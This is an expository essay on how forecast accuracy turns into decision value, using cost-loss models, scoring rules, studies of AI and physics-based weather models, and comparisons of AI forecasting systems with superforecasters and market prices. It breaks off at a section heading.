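Suppose users' thresholds are evenly distributed between 0% and 100%, the true chance is 30%, and the forecast is 50%. Users with thresholds between 30% and 50%, a fifth of the total, protect when they should not. Their regret ranges from 0 to 0.2 of the possible loss and averages 0.1. The average regret over all users is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the possible loss.

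If the forecast improves to 40%, only a tenth of users act wrongly, and their average regret is 0.05. The average over all users falls to 0.005. Halving the error halves both the number of wrong decisions and the cost of each one, so it removes three-quarters of the regret. In general,

$$\int_{\min(p,q)}^{\max(p,q)} |t-p|\,dt = \frac{(q-p)^2}{2}$$

In this example, the first halving of the error saves 0.015 per user, the second saves less than 0.004, and the third saves less than 0.001.

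This also helps explain why ensembles of more than 30 to 50 runs improved the Brier skill score little in Richardson's idealised calculation. If the weather model is perfect and an event has true probability *p*, the share of *n* independent runs that produce the event estimates *p* with a mean squared error of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The average regret is half of that. For an event with a 50% chance, it is 0.0125 with 10 runs and 0.0025 with 50, so adding more runs beyond 50 could reduce it by at most 0.0025.

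Decision value flattens as a forecast approaches the true probability. New information works differently because it changes the true probability. More runs of the same weather model bring the forecast closer to the chance of rain given today's observations, but data from a new satellite may change that chance from 50% to 80%. The noisy signal in the table brings new information as it improves. Its value rises in a straight line until the signal is perfect, because each extra point of accuracy prevents the same number of misses and false alarms.

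For evenly distributed users, a calibrated forecast that moves the probability from the base rate *r* to *q* is worth (*q* − *r*)²/2 on average, so a 10-point movement is worth four times as much as a 5-point one. Because of the squaring, small amounts of new information add almost no value, and small remaining errors lose little.

### The Brier score as an average over users

The quadratic formula also shows why the Brier score amounts to an average over evenly distributed users. A clairvoyant's forecast always equals the outcome *o*, which is 1 or 0. Replacing *p* with *o* in the formula shows that evenly distributed users who rely on the forecast *q* do worse than the clairvoyant by an average of (*q* − *o*)²/2. Averaged over many occasions, this shortfall is half the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) also gives this identity.

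Richardson credits a 1966 paper by Murphy with linking the Brier score to users' costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics to another 1966 paper, by Shuford and colleagues, and credits Schervish (1989) with interpreting it in terms of decisions with different cost ratios.

The Brier skill score is therefore the total saving that users with evenly distributed thresholds make from the forecast, divided by their total saving from a perfect one. For the noisy signal at *a* = 0.9, it is 0.39, but the benefit depends heavily on the user's threshold. Users with a threshold of 10% get 80% of the value of a perfect forecast, those at 30% get 51%, and those at 50% or more get nothing.

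A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish with showing that every such rule, not only the Brier score, is a mixture of the losses from errors at different decision thresholds. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing which users count most, even if the person choosing it has no particular users in mind.

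The logarithmic score, for example, penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Flores and colleagues show that it weights each threshold by 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], which is very large near 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, and another says 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. Both are off by 0.9 points, so the Brier score penalises them equally on average. The logarithmic score penalises the first error nearly 90 times as much. The heavier penalty makes sense if, for many users, protecting against a disaster costs very little compared with the loss it would cause. Users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1% who rely on the first forecast won't protect themselves when they should.

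Doctors have objected to the Brier score because it counts thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging regret over only a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision. This can reverse the ranking of two errors. A forecast of 60% when the true chance is 90% doesn't change the decision of any clinician whose threshold is in that range, while a forecast of 20% when the true chance is 5% leads nearly all of them to the wrong decision. But the Brier score penalises the first error four times as much as the second.

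If users cluster around some thresholds without a sharp cut-off, average regret must be weighted by *f*(*t*), the share of users near each threshold *t*. For small errors, average regret is then about *f*(*p*)(*q* − *p*)²/2. Halving a small error still removes about three-quarters of the regret, but the size of that regret depends on how many users have thresholds near the true probability *p*.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a weighting for medical decisions in which missing a disease is usually much worse than treating a healthy patient. The weight peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, where a missed case is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. With this weighting, a small error near 12.5% loses about 3.5 times as much value as it would if users' thresholds were evenly distributed, while the same error near 60% loses only about 7% as much as it would under that even distribution. This is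 why Richardson's large ensembles kept helping users with low cost-loss ratios after the Brier score had levelled off.

Sharma designed an objective for training forecasting models that gives extra weight to thresholds users may have, and proved that it gives a better guarantee on worst-case regret. The key number in that guarantee was 30% lower than with the Brier score. But in tests on artificial data, the models trained this way did not consistently make better decisions. When the model could represent the true probabilities, training with the ordinary logarithmic score produced the lowest regret. When it could not, the new objective and the Brier score performed almost identically, and both produced about 4% less regret than the logarithmic score. The tests used only simple models, so they are weak evidence about large neural networks.

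### Diminishing returns depend on the unit

Whether returns to accuracy diminish also depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a power company must schedule tomorrow's output, and its loss is the squared difference between output and demand. It does best by scheduling the demand it expects given the forecast. Its average loss is the variance in demand that the forecast leaves unexplained, so the relative economic value equals the share of variance explained. If demand on average matches the forecast at every forecast level, this share is the square of the correlation between forecast and demand.

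| Correlation with demand | Variance explained, which equals relative economic value | Typical error, as a share of the error with no forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether returns to accuracy increase, stay constant or diminish depends on how accuracy is measured, even when the forecasts and the decision are the same. Returns increase when the measure is correlation, since going from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.04 to the value and going from 0.8 to 1 adds 0.36. They are constant when the measure is variance explained. They diminish when the measure is the typical error, since cutting it from 1 to 0.8 adds 0.36 and cutting it from 0.2 to 0 adds only 0.04.

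Decision value could also be compared with the number of measurements used in the forecast. Suppose the company takes independent measurements of demand, each with noise variance equal to the variance of demand. If demand and noise are normally distributed, *n* measurements explain *n*/(*n* + 1) of the variance in demand. The first measurement provides half the value of a perfect forecast, the second adds a sixth, and the third a twelfth.

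Even this pattern does not always hold. Chade and Schlee construct a decision in which each extra observation is worth more than the one before, although their example requires payoffs with no upper limit. They also report a theorem by Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith that if there are only finitely many actions and possible states of the world, the value of each extra observation must eventually fall.

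Radner and Stiglitz acknowledged this weakness in their result, writing that the marginal value of information "depends, of course, on the way the quantity of information is measured". Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average. If the agent can choose the most useful information of each amount, the value never has increasing returns, because an agent with half the budget can get the best full-budget information on a random half of occasions and so obtain at least half the value. If the agent instead gets the least useful information of each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless. A forecaster can therefore avoid the initial stretch where small improvements add no value by focusing on what the user needs to decide, rather than getting slightly better in general.

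However, changing the unit cannot make a bad purchase worthwhile because, as Chade and Schlee point out, it relabels the costs as well as the benefits. If the first small amount of information has no marginal value but has a marginal cost, buying a little of it is a net loss in any unit. When deciding how much to spend on prediction, it is useful to compare the extra value with the extra money, time or computing power required.

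### How many decisions are close calls

The quadratic formula assumes that users have a variety of thresholds. Sharma proves that it can fail when they all share one. Suppose everyone's threshold is 30%, the true chance is 28% and the forecast is 32%. The error is 4 points and the regret is 2. If the true chance is 29% and the forecast is 31%, the error is 2 points and the regret is 1, so halving the error halves the regret instead of quartering it.

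A single user's average regret can still grow with the square of the forecast error if the true probability varies between occasions. Suppose a user with a threshold of 30% and a possible loss of 100 faces true probabilities evenly distributed between 20% and 40%. If forecasts are always 10 points too high, the user wrongly protects on half of all occasions, and the average regret is 2.5 per occasion. If they are 5 points too high, the average regret is about 0.6. But if the true probability is always below 15% or above 80%, a forecast that is 10 points too high never changes the user's action, so improving it has no value.

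These examples follow a general rule. If no forecast is off by more than *e*, a user can act wrongly only when the true probability is within *e* of the threshold, and each wrong action adds at most *e* of regret. Average regret is therefore at most *e* times the share of decisions within *e* of their threshold.

Statisticians call an assumption about the share of decisions near the threshold a margin condition. Jean-Yves Audibert and Alexandre Tsybakov used one in 2007 to show how quickly a classifier's mistakes decline as its probability estimates improve. In the usual form, the share of decisions within a distance *e* of the threshold is at most a constant times *e*<sup>*k*</sup>. Average regret is then at most a constant times *e*<sup>1+*k*</sup>. If *k* is 0, any share of decisions may be near the threshold, and halving the error *e* halves this limit. If *k* is 1, as when the probabilities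 are evenly distributed, the limit falls to a quarter. If *k* is 2, even fewer decisions are near the threshold, and the limit falls to an eighth.

Amir-massoud Farahmand extended the idea in 2011 to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much long-term reward to expect from each action. The action gap is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the second best. If the agent's estimate for each action is off by less than half the gap, it still chooses the best one. An agent that mostly faces wide gaps can therefore act almost perfectly with rather poor predictions, and more accurate ones would change few of its actions.

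## What studies of real forecasts have found

Weather forecasting is the best-measured case of prediction feeding into decisions, because weather services issue forecasts every day and record what happened. Researchers can also study a recent change in forecasting skill. For decades the best forecasts came from physics-based models, which solve equations for how the atmosphere moves. Machine-learning models trained on past weather now rival or beat them on many measures of accuracy.

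Some researchers estimate the potential value of forecasts by simulating users who act perfectly on every one. Others use records of deaths, damage and farming choices to estimate what people actually gained.

### Two weather models and three decisions

Raeth and Ludwig simulated decisions about frost, heat and wind power in Europe, using forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and from ArchesWeatherGen (Arches), a machine-learning model. Each model made 50 forecasts at a time, up to 15 days ahead, throughout 2021.

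Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather decisions with published cost functions, so they wrote plausible ones. In the frost task, a farmer chooses whether to protect plants. If the temperature falls to a danger level or below, unprotected plants die, at a cost of 10*r*, where *r* is an adjustable weight, and protection costs nothing. If the temperature stays at least 3°C above that level, unprotected plants are unharmed, and protection costs 10(1 − *r*). In between, either choice has a partial cost. Ignoring the in-between temperatures, the farmer should protect when the chance of a killing frost exceeds 1 − *r*, which is 30% when *r* is 0.7. Raeth and Ludwig varied *r*, and moved the danger temperature between −4°C and 4°C, to represent farmers with different costs and crops.

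The heat task has the same structure, with danger temperatures of 30°C to 38°C and an authority that can pay to protect vulnerable people. In the wind task, a power producer either promises to deliver some share of its capacity, in steps of 10%, or shuts off its turbines at a small fixed cost. A bigger promise earns more, but the producer pays a penalty for any shortfall.

For each place and day, the simulated user took the action with the lowest average cost across the 50 forecasts. Raeth and Ludwig then worked out what that action would have cost in the weather that followed.

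They also measured decision calibration, which comes from a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues. A forecast is decision-calibrated if the costs users expect when they act on it match the costs they incur, and the difference between the two is the cost gap. A farmer who expects frost to cost 2 a night and ends up paying 5 has a cost gap of 3. Unlike ordinary calibration, which for a temperature forecast concerns every temperature, decision calibration concerns only the errors that affect the user's costs.

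A forecast can have a small cost gap and still have little value. When penalties were high and forecasts were for many days ahead, wind producers often did best to shut off their turbines. They could predict the cost of a shutdown exactly, so their cost gap on those days was zero even though the forecast earned them nothing.

The cost gap in this study also includes some unavoidable uncertainty. Suppose a user rightly leaves a possible loss of 100 unprotected because its true chance is 20%. The user expects to lose 20 and does so on average. But each time the actual loss is either 100 or nothing, so the gap is 80 one time in five and 20 the rest of the time, an average of 32. Raeth and Ludwig took the gap on each occasion before averaging, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast would show a gap. Users' actual costs are a better guide to decision value.

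To compare the models as forecasts, they used standard tests, including the continuous ranked probability score. This score adds up the Brier scores for every temperature (or wind speed) that the weather might exceed. On temperature, the two models scored about the same, with Arches slightly worse for night-time temperatures 7 and 10 days ahead. The simulated decisions showed larger differences:

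| Decision | Days ahead | Cost gap with Arches, compared with ECMWF | Costs incurred with Arches, compared with ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost, hardy plants | 15 | Up to 19% smaller | Up to 15% lower |
| Frost, sensitive plants | 15 | Up to 15% larger | Up to 11% higher |
| Heat, high danger temperatures | 10 | Up to 18% smaller | Up to 9% lower |
| Wind power, highest penalty | 1 | Smaller | Slightly lower |

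Arches was better for growers whose plants die only in a hard frost, and ECMWF's ensemble was better for growers whose plants die in mild cold. A grower could not have learned this from the models' overall scores. Raeth and Ludwig found no consistent bias at 10 to 15 days. Such a bias could have produced the pattern, because a model that runs too cold triggers more protection and so helps the users most worried about missing a frost. The differences also remained when missed frosts and false alarms were counted as equally bad.

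In the heat task, the ranking also varied by region, and Arches did better in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. At a danger temperature of 36°C, the two models led to identical costs in much of central Europe because it never got hot enough there for either model's forecasts to trigger protection, so more skilful forecasts could not have helped.

In the wind power task, Arches had a slightly worse overall score than ECMWF's ensemble one day ahead, when most wind power is traded, but led to slightly lower costs. The ensemble slightly overestimated wind speeds at that lead time, which makes producers promise too much power. Raeth and Ludwig suspect that overall scores were a fairly good guide in this task because a producer's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds rather than on one critical value.

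The percentages in the table are the largest differences across many combinations of settings, in a single year, on a coarse grid with points about 170 km apart from north to south. They also compare the models with each other rather than with the base rate, so fifteen days ahead, one model could save a grower 15% compared with the other even if neither was much better than knowing how often frost occurs at that time of year.

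### AI forecasts of severe weather

*GenCast*, from Google DeepMind, was the first machine-learning ensemble to outperform ECMWF's ensemble overall. In tests on 2019 weather, it was significantly more accurate on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast range. Its largest improvements in the continuous ranked probability score were often between 10% and 30%.

GenCast's advantage in relative economic value could be much larger. For heat so extreme that a place would expect it about once in seven years, its one-day forecasts had 1.9 times the value of ECMWF's to a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. For tropical cyclones and a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, the value of GenCast's forecasts was 11% higher than that of ECMWF's one day ahead, 38% higher at three days and 106% higher at five.

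Those cyclone figures are percentages of ECMWF's value, which shrinks as the range increases, so GenCast's absolute gains at short and long range may differ much less than the percentages do. If ECMWF's value were, for illustration, 0.70 at one day and 0.10 at five, gains of 11% and 106% would add about 0.08 and 0.11.

Newer systems have extended the period over which forecasts are useful. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model that predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. The model first predicts the large-scale structure of a storm, which stays predictable for longer, and then generates several versions of the local detail. For the most intense rain, its six-hour forecasts were as good as the three-hour forecasts of NowcastNet, the leading earlier model. The paper also calculates relative economic value for rain above 16 and 32 mm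 an hour in the United States. At four and six hours ahead, the older methods had almost no value, while MW-Nowcast still had positive value for users with a broad range of cost-loss ratios.

Two features of the test make it hard to say how much value users would get in practice. Wang and colleagues chose test cases with severe storms, so heavy rain was more common in the test than it would be in everyday use. Since value peaks where the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, the users who benefit most in everyday use would probably have lower ratios than those who benefited most in the test. The ensembles also had only four members, too few to help anyone who should act on a 5% risk.

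In the same tests, an accuracy score again failed to reflect what matters to users. PySTEPS, an older method that moves existing rain across the map, beat NowcastNet on the continuous ranked probability score even though it is poor at predicting heavy rain hours ahead. The score weights every location equally, and cautious forecasts of light rain score well in most locations.

Physics-based and machine-learning models also tend to make different mistakes about extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examined forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model missed the fewest records, but it predicted 52% more heat records than occurred. The three machine-learning models, which each issue a single forecast, predicted too few records of every type. A score calculated only from days when a record occurred leaves out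 false alarms, so it favours models that produce many of them. Machine-learning models that issue probabilities may do better on extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that they outperform physics-based models on record heat.

Whether a miss or a false alarm is worse depends on the user. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*, by Olivetti, Messori and colleagues (2026), compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model with AIFS, its machine-learning model. In some southern European cities, the physics-based model was better for users with cheap protection because it caught more events. AIFS was better for users with expensive protection because it raised fewer false alarms.

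The cost-loss formula shows how this reversal happens. Suppose an event has a base rate of 20% and causes a loss of 100. One model catches 90% of events and raises a false alarm on 20% of other occasions, while a more selective model catches 70% and raises a false alarm on 5%. If protection costs 10, following the first model costs 5.4 per occasion on average, compared with 7.8 for the selective one. If protection costs 40, the first model costs 15.6 and the selective one costs 13.2.

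Assumptions about penalties can reverse the ranking again. If damage from earlier misses makes each new miss cost 200 instead of 100, the first model costs less even when protection costs 40, at 17.6 compared with 19.2. If false alarms make people ignore later warnings, the selective model gains an advantage. Olivetti and colleagues found that such assumptions often substantially changed the conclusions they would have drawn from accuracy alone. However, they chose the penalties themselves, and their five-day-ahead forecasts covered only about a year. A single city has few extreme events in a year, so the study is better evidence that rankings can change than of which model a particular city should use.

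### Lives, damage and farming decisions

*The Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* (Farkas, Linsenmeier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 175 journal articles and 15 policy reports. Most studies used theoretical models, fewer used observations of what people did, and fewer still used experiments. Even within a single subsector, the estimated benefits differed by several orders of magnitude.

One of the larger observational studies is about temperature forecasts and deaths. More accurate forecasts don't necessarily save lives. Suppose a forecast that is two degrees too mild causes ten extra deaths, while one that is two degrees too extreme prevents ten because people take more care. If both errors are equally common, eliminating them would not change the total number of deaths. Accuracy reduces deaths only if the harm from errors in one direction outweighs any benefit from errors in the other.

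Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared data on all deaths in the United States over twelve years with the weather forecasts for the same period. Forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, but forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them, so the errors did not cancel out. They estimated that making forecasts 50% more accurate would save 2,200 lives a year, and that the public would be willing to pay $112 billion for that improvement over the rest of the century. Because the study is observational, the estimate assumes that days with forecasts that were too mild did not differ in some other way that affected deaths.

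Hurricane forecasts show more clearly what people do between a forecast and its outcome. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) studied, county by county, the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. In a 2026 revision, they found that counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection, such as police overtime during evacuations, than counties with a forecast of weaker winds.

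Among counties with similar actual wind and rain, a forecast that underestimated the wind speed by 10 metres per second (22 mph) added $220 million in damage per county, or more than $5,500 per person. It also added $20 million per county in federal recovery spending.

Molina and Rudik estimated that improvements in wind forecasts since 2007 cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane, which is more than the federal government spent on all weather forecasting in 2015. The total includes the money people spend on protection, much of which leaves no record. They showed that they could value better forecasts without measuring this spending directly, by estimating how damage and recovery costs rise with the square of the forecast error.

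Surveys produce much lower figures. Molina and Rudik report that households in hurricane-prone areas valued recent forecast improvements at about $300 million a year in total. At the rate of landfalls in their data, $2 billion per hurricane is about $3.4 billion a year, more than ten times as much. Households may not know how much damage forecasts prevent, and governments receive some of the savings.

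In observational studies, researchers have to separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the weather it describes. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *The value of forecasts*, randomly assigned 250 Indian villages to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, to receive an offer of insurance, or to receive neither. The trial took place in Telangana, where, according to NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India*, the monsoon brings 80% of the year's rain and the average farm has one hectare of land. (NBER is the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that publishes economists' working papers.)

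The forecast came about 40 days before the monsoon, early enough for farmers to change what they planted. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that it was about 73% accurate when tested on the past fifty years, and that it had been right in each of the last ten years. A forecast that is right 73% of the time has only a 4% chance of being right ten years in a row, so either the forecast had improved or its recent record was due to luck.

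The forecast changed what farmers believed about the season. They then changed how much land they cultivated, which crops they grew, how much they spent on inputs such as seed and fertiliser, and what business they did off the farm. The forecast was therefore accurate enough, though imperfect, to change many farmers' decisions. Farmers must act on a forecast for it to have value, but a change in planting doesn't measure how much better off they are.

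Randomising whole villages makes farmers without the forecast less likely to hear it from a neighbour. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India kharif 2025* describes a similar design for a later programme, in which whole administrative blocks in the state of Odisha are randomly assigned.

### Why users gain less than they could

Most people have to find out how reliable a forecast is by using it. In the 2009 paper *What is the true value of forecasts?*, Antony Millner modelled users who learn this through reinforcement, meaning that they repeat choices that have worked out well and drop those that have not.

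Suppose a forecast has a relative economic value of 0.5, and a user follows it 70% of the time and relies on the base rate otherwise. If the lapses are unrelated to the weather, the user gets 70% of that value, or 0.35.

Millner found the largest shortfall for forecasts of intermediate skill and for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios. A likely reason is that a poor forecast has little value to lose, while an excellent one is right so often that users soon learn to follow it. Users with very low or very high cost-loss ratios also lose little by ignoring a forecast, because it has little value to them.

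If people follow better forecasts more often, an improvement in skill can raise realised value by more than potential value. Suppose a forecast's potential value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the user follows it 80% of the time instead of 70%. Realised value then rises from 0.35 to 0.48, a gain of 0.13. An agent that kept a record of the forecaster's errors and calculated its own threshold would already get the full 0.5 from the old forecast, more than Millner's users do, so it would gain only 0.10 from the improvement.

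Millner's result comes from a model, not from measurements of users. The model leaves out other reasons for ignoring forecasts, such as having no money to act on them.

### Whether the latest gains still pay

NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* suggests that returns diminish as forecast errors shrink. It reports that the typical error in forecast wind speeds varied between 13 and 20 mph before a federal improvement programme began after the 2005 season. The error fell to around 10 mph by 2013 and has since stayed between 9 and 13 mph.

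If costs rise with the square of the error, as Molina and Rudik assume, cutting the typical error from 15 to 10 mph removes 125 units of squared error (225 − 100). Cutting it from 10 to 5 mph would remove 75, and eliminating the remaining 10 mph entirely would remove 100. By this rough calculation, the improvement already made was worth more than a perfect wind forecast would add. However, these diminishing returns follow from the assumed formula, and the study did not test them separately. Molina and Rudik also expect climate change to make hurricanes harder to predict, which would increase the value of further improvements.

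Even so, the remaining errors can add up to serious harm when a forecast affects a whole country. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the remaining errors in temperature forecasts would save thousands of lives a year, even though forecasts were already good during the years they studied. Lemoine, Shrader and Bakkensen write in *Weather forecast accuracy is crucial in a heat wave* that even one degree can make the difference between life and death. A one-degree error changes few people's decisions on any given day, but hundreds of millions of people rely on the same forecasts.

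The benefits are also uneven. All the measured value of better hurricane forecasts came from counties that experienced hurricane-force winds. In simulations by Almeida and colleagues, the value of their AI ensemble's temperature forecasts shifted towards users with lower cost-loss ratios from the seventh day onwards. The cost-loss model predicts this shift, because long-range forecasts rarely give a probability high enough to justify expensive protection. The same system's wind forecasts had a small value, and only for the first few days.

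For some users, an earlier forecast is worth more than a more accurate one. MW-Nowcast's extra three hours could let a city close roads or move emergency crews before a flood. Relative economic value doesn't capture this benefit, because it compares each forecast with a perfect one issued at the same time and assumes that the user's options stay the same. The Telangana farmers likewise needed the monsoon forecast before they decided what to plant, so even a perfect forecast issued the day before the rains would come too late.

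## How well AI systems forecast and how much room is left

Elections, wars and interest-rate decisions have no daily record like the weather's, so researchers usually compare AI forecasts of them with those of skilled people. The standard choice is superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term after reporting in a 2005 book that experts on politics and economics predicted events barely better than chance.

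By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on typical forecasting tournament questions. People disagree about how much better any forecaster could get.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

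The institute reports accuracy as 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the scores as of October: 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models with no special tuning. A forecaster who gave 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't would also score 68.9.

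The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The top AI system came from a company called Cassi AI. It splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It trailed the superforecasters, but if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

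The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different, later questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for the difference in questions, but acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It promised new superforecasts for autumn 2026, and in mid-October Harford reported that the institute was still gathering them.

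Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied within days in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. It also objected that some "market questions", such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the 2024 baseline is a real weakness. Metaculus avoids it by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week.

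### The Metaculus tournaments

Several times a year, the online forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten AI systems, or bots, that did best on a separate set of questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

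For a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals said 60% and the bots said 54%, the bots score about −10.5. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the series up to date:

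| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −7 to 6 |

(The last interval is an estimate from the published p-value of 0.935.)

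The bots showed no clear improvement in the first four seasons and then nearly matched the professionals. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of one percent less. But the summer sample is too small to rule out a lead of several points for either side.

The best individual forecasters were still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer's individual ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

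Two forecasters with the same average score can suit different users, as the weather models showed. In the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won it for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in late August a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but he compares these results to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

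Tournament rankings can be misleading, partly because many entrants answer only some of the questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of a bot that Metaculus ran in the spring Cup. It ranked 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

### What AI forecasts add to a market price

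If a user can look up a market price, that price is the baseline for judging a forecaster. A forecaster can match superforecasters without improving on it. ForecastBench makes it easy to check forecasts against a market price because it gives entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts to compare a benchmark's entrants with the market. The benchmark's scoring rule subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's, so an entrant as accurate as the market scores zero. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correction for multiple tests.

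Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's, respectively. If many entries were only as good as the market, a couple would score this well by luck. Dominus still takes these two seriously because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

Dominus describes 442 entrants as doing worse than the price they were shown, which is somewhat unfair because the scoring rule compares them with the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 instead of 0.0843. An entrant that copied the price it saw would therefore score worse than the market and could easily be among the 442. Some entrants could search the web for the newer price, but Dominus could not tell which ones did.

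The same analysis also compares entrants with the market price they were shown. Copying that price would have scored about 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher. Most AI forecasters were therefore still no more accurate than the price they were given.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own baseline models relied heavily on the market price. Without it, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying the price, so their adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

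Good Judgment had raised the same suspicion about copying, noting that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices.

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still contain information the price lacks, so a user who combined the two might do better than with the price alone. Most decisions also have no market to consult. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Without a market, the user may have only a rough base rate or a guess, so an AI forecast of ordinary accuracy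 could be a large improvement.

Comparing scores on market questions also requires care because the index changes over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on these questions and the best AI 75.8. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their index fell because newer questions had raised the average difficulty that the institute uses to convert Brier scores into index points.

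### Forecasts that depend on what the agent does

The photographer's decision to travel doesn't affect the rain, but a government's decision to require vaccination can affect how many people die. The government therefore needs two forecasts, one for deaths if it requires vaccination and one for deaths if it doesn't. Parity on ordinary questions doesn't show that AI systems are good at these conditional forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander's article and found that AI systems then did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions, though they had no up-to-date measurements.

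Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose the economy tends to do badly after the opposition wins an election. That could be because the opposition's policies are harmful, or because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already failing. A voter who wants to help the economy needs to know which explanation is right, and past outcomes alone may not be enough to tell. Researchers at the institute are studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

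According to Alexander, both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then solved one.

### How much of the remaining error is irreducible

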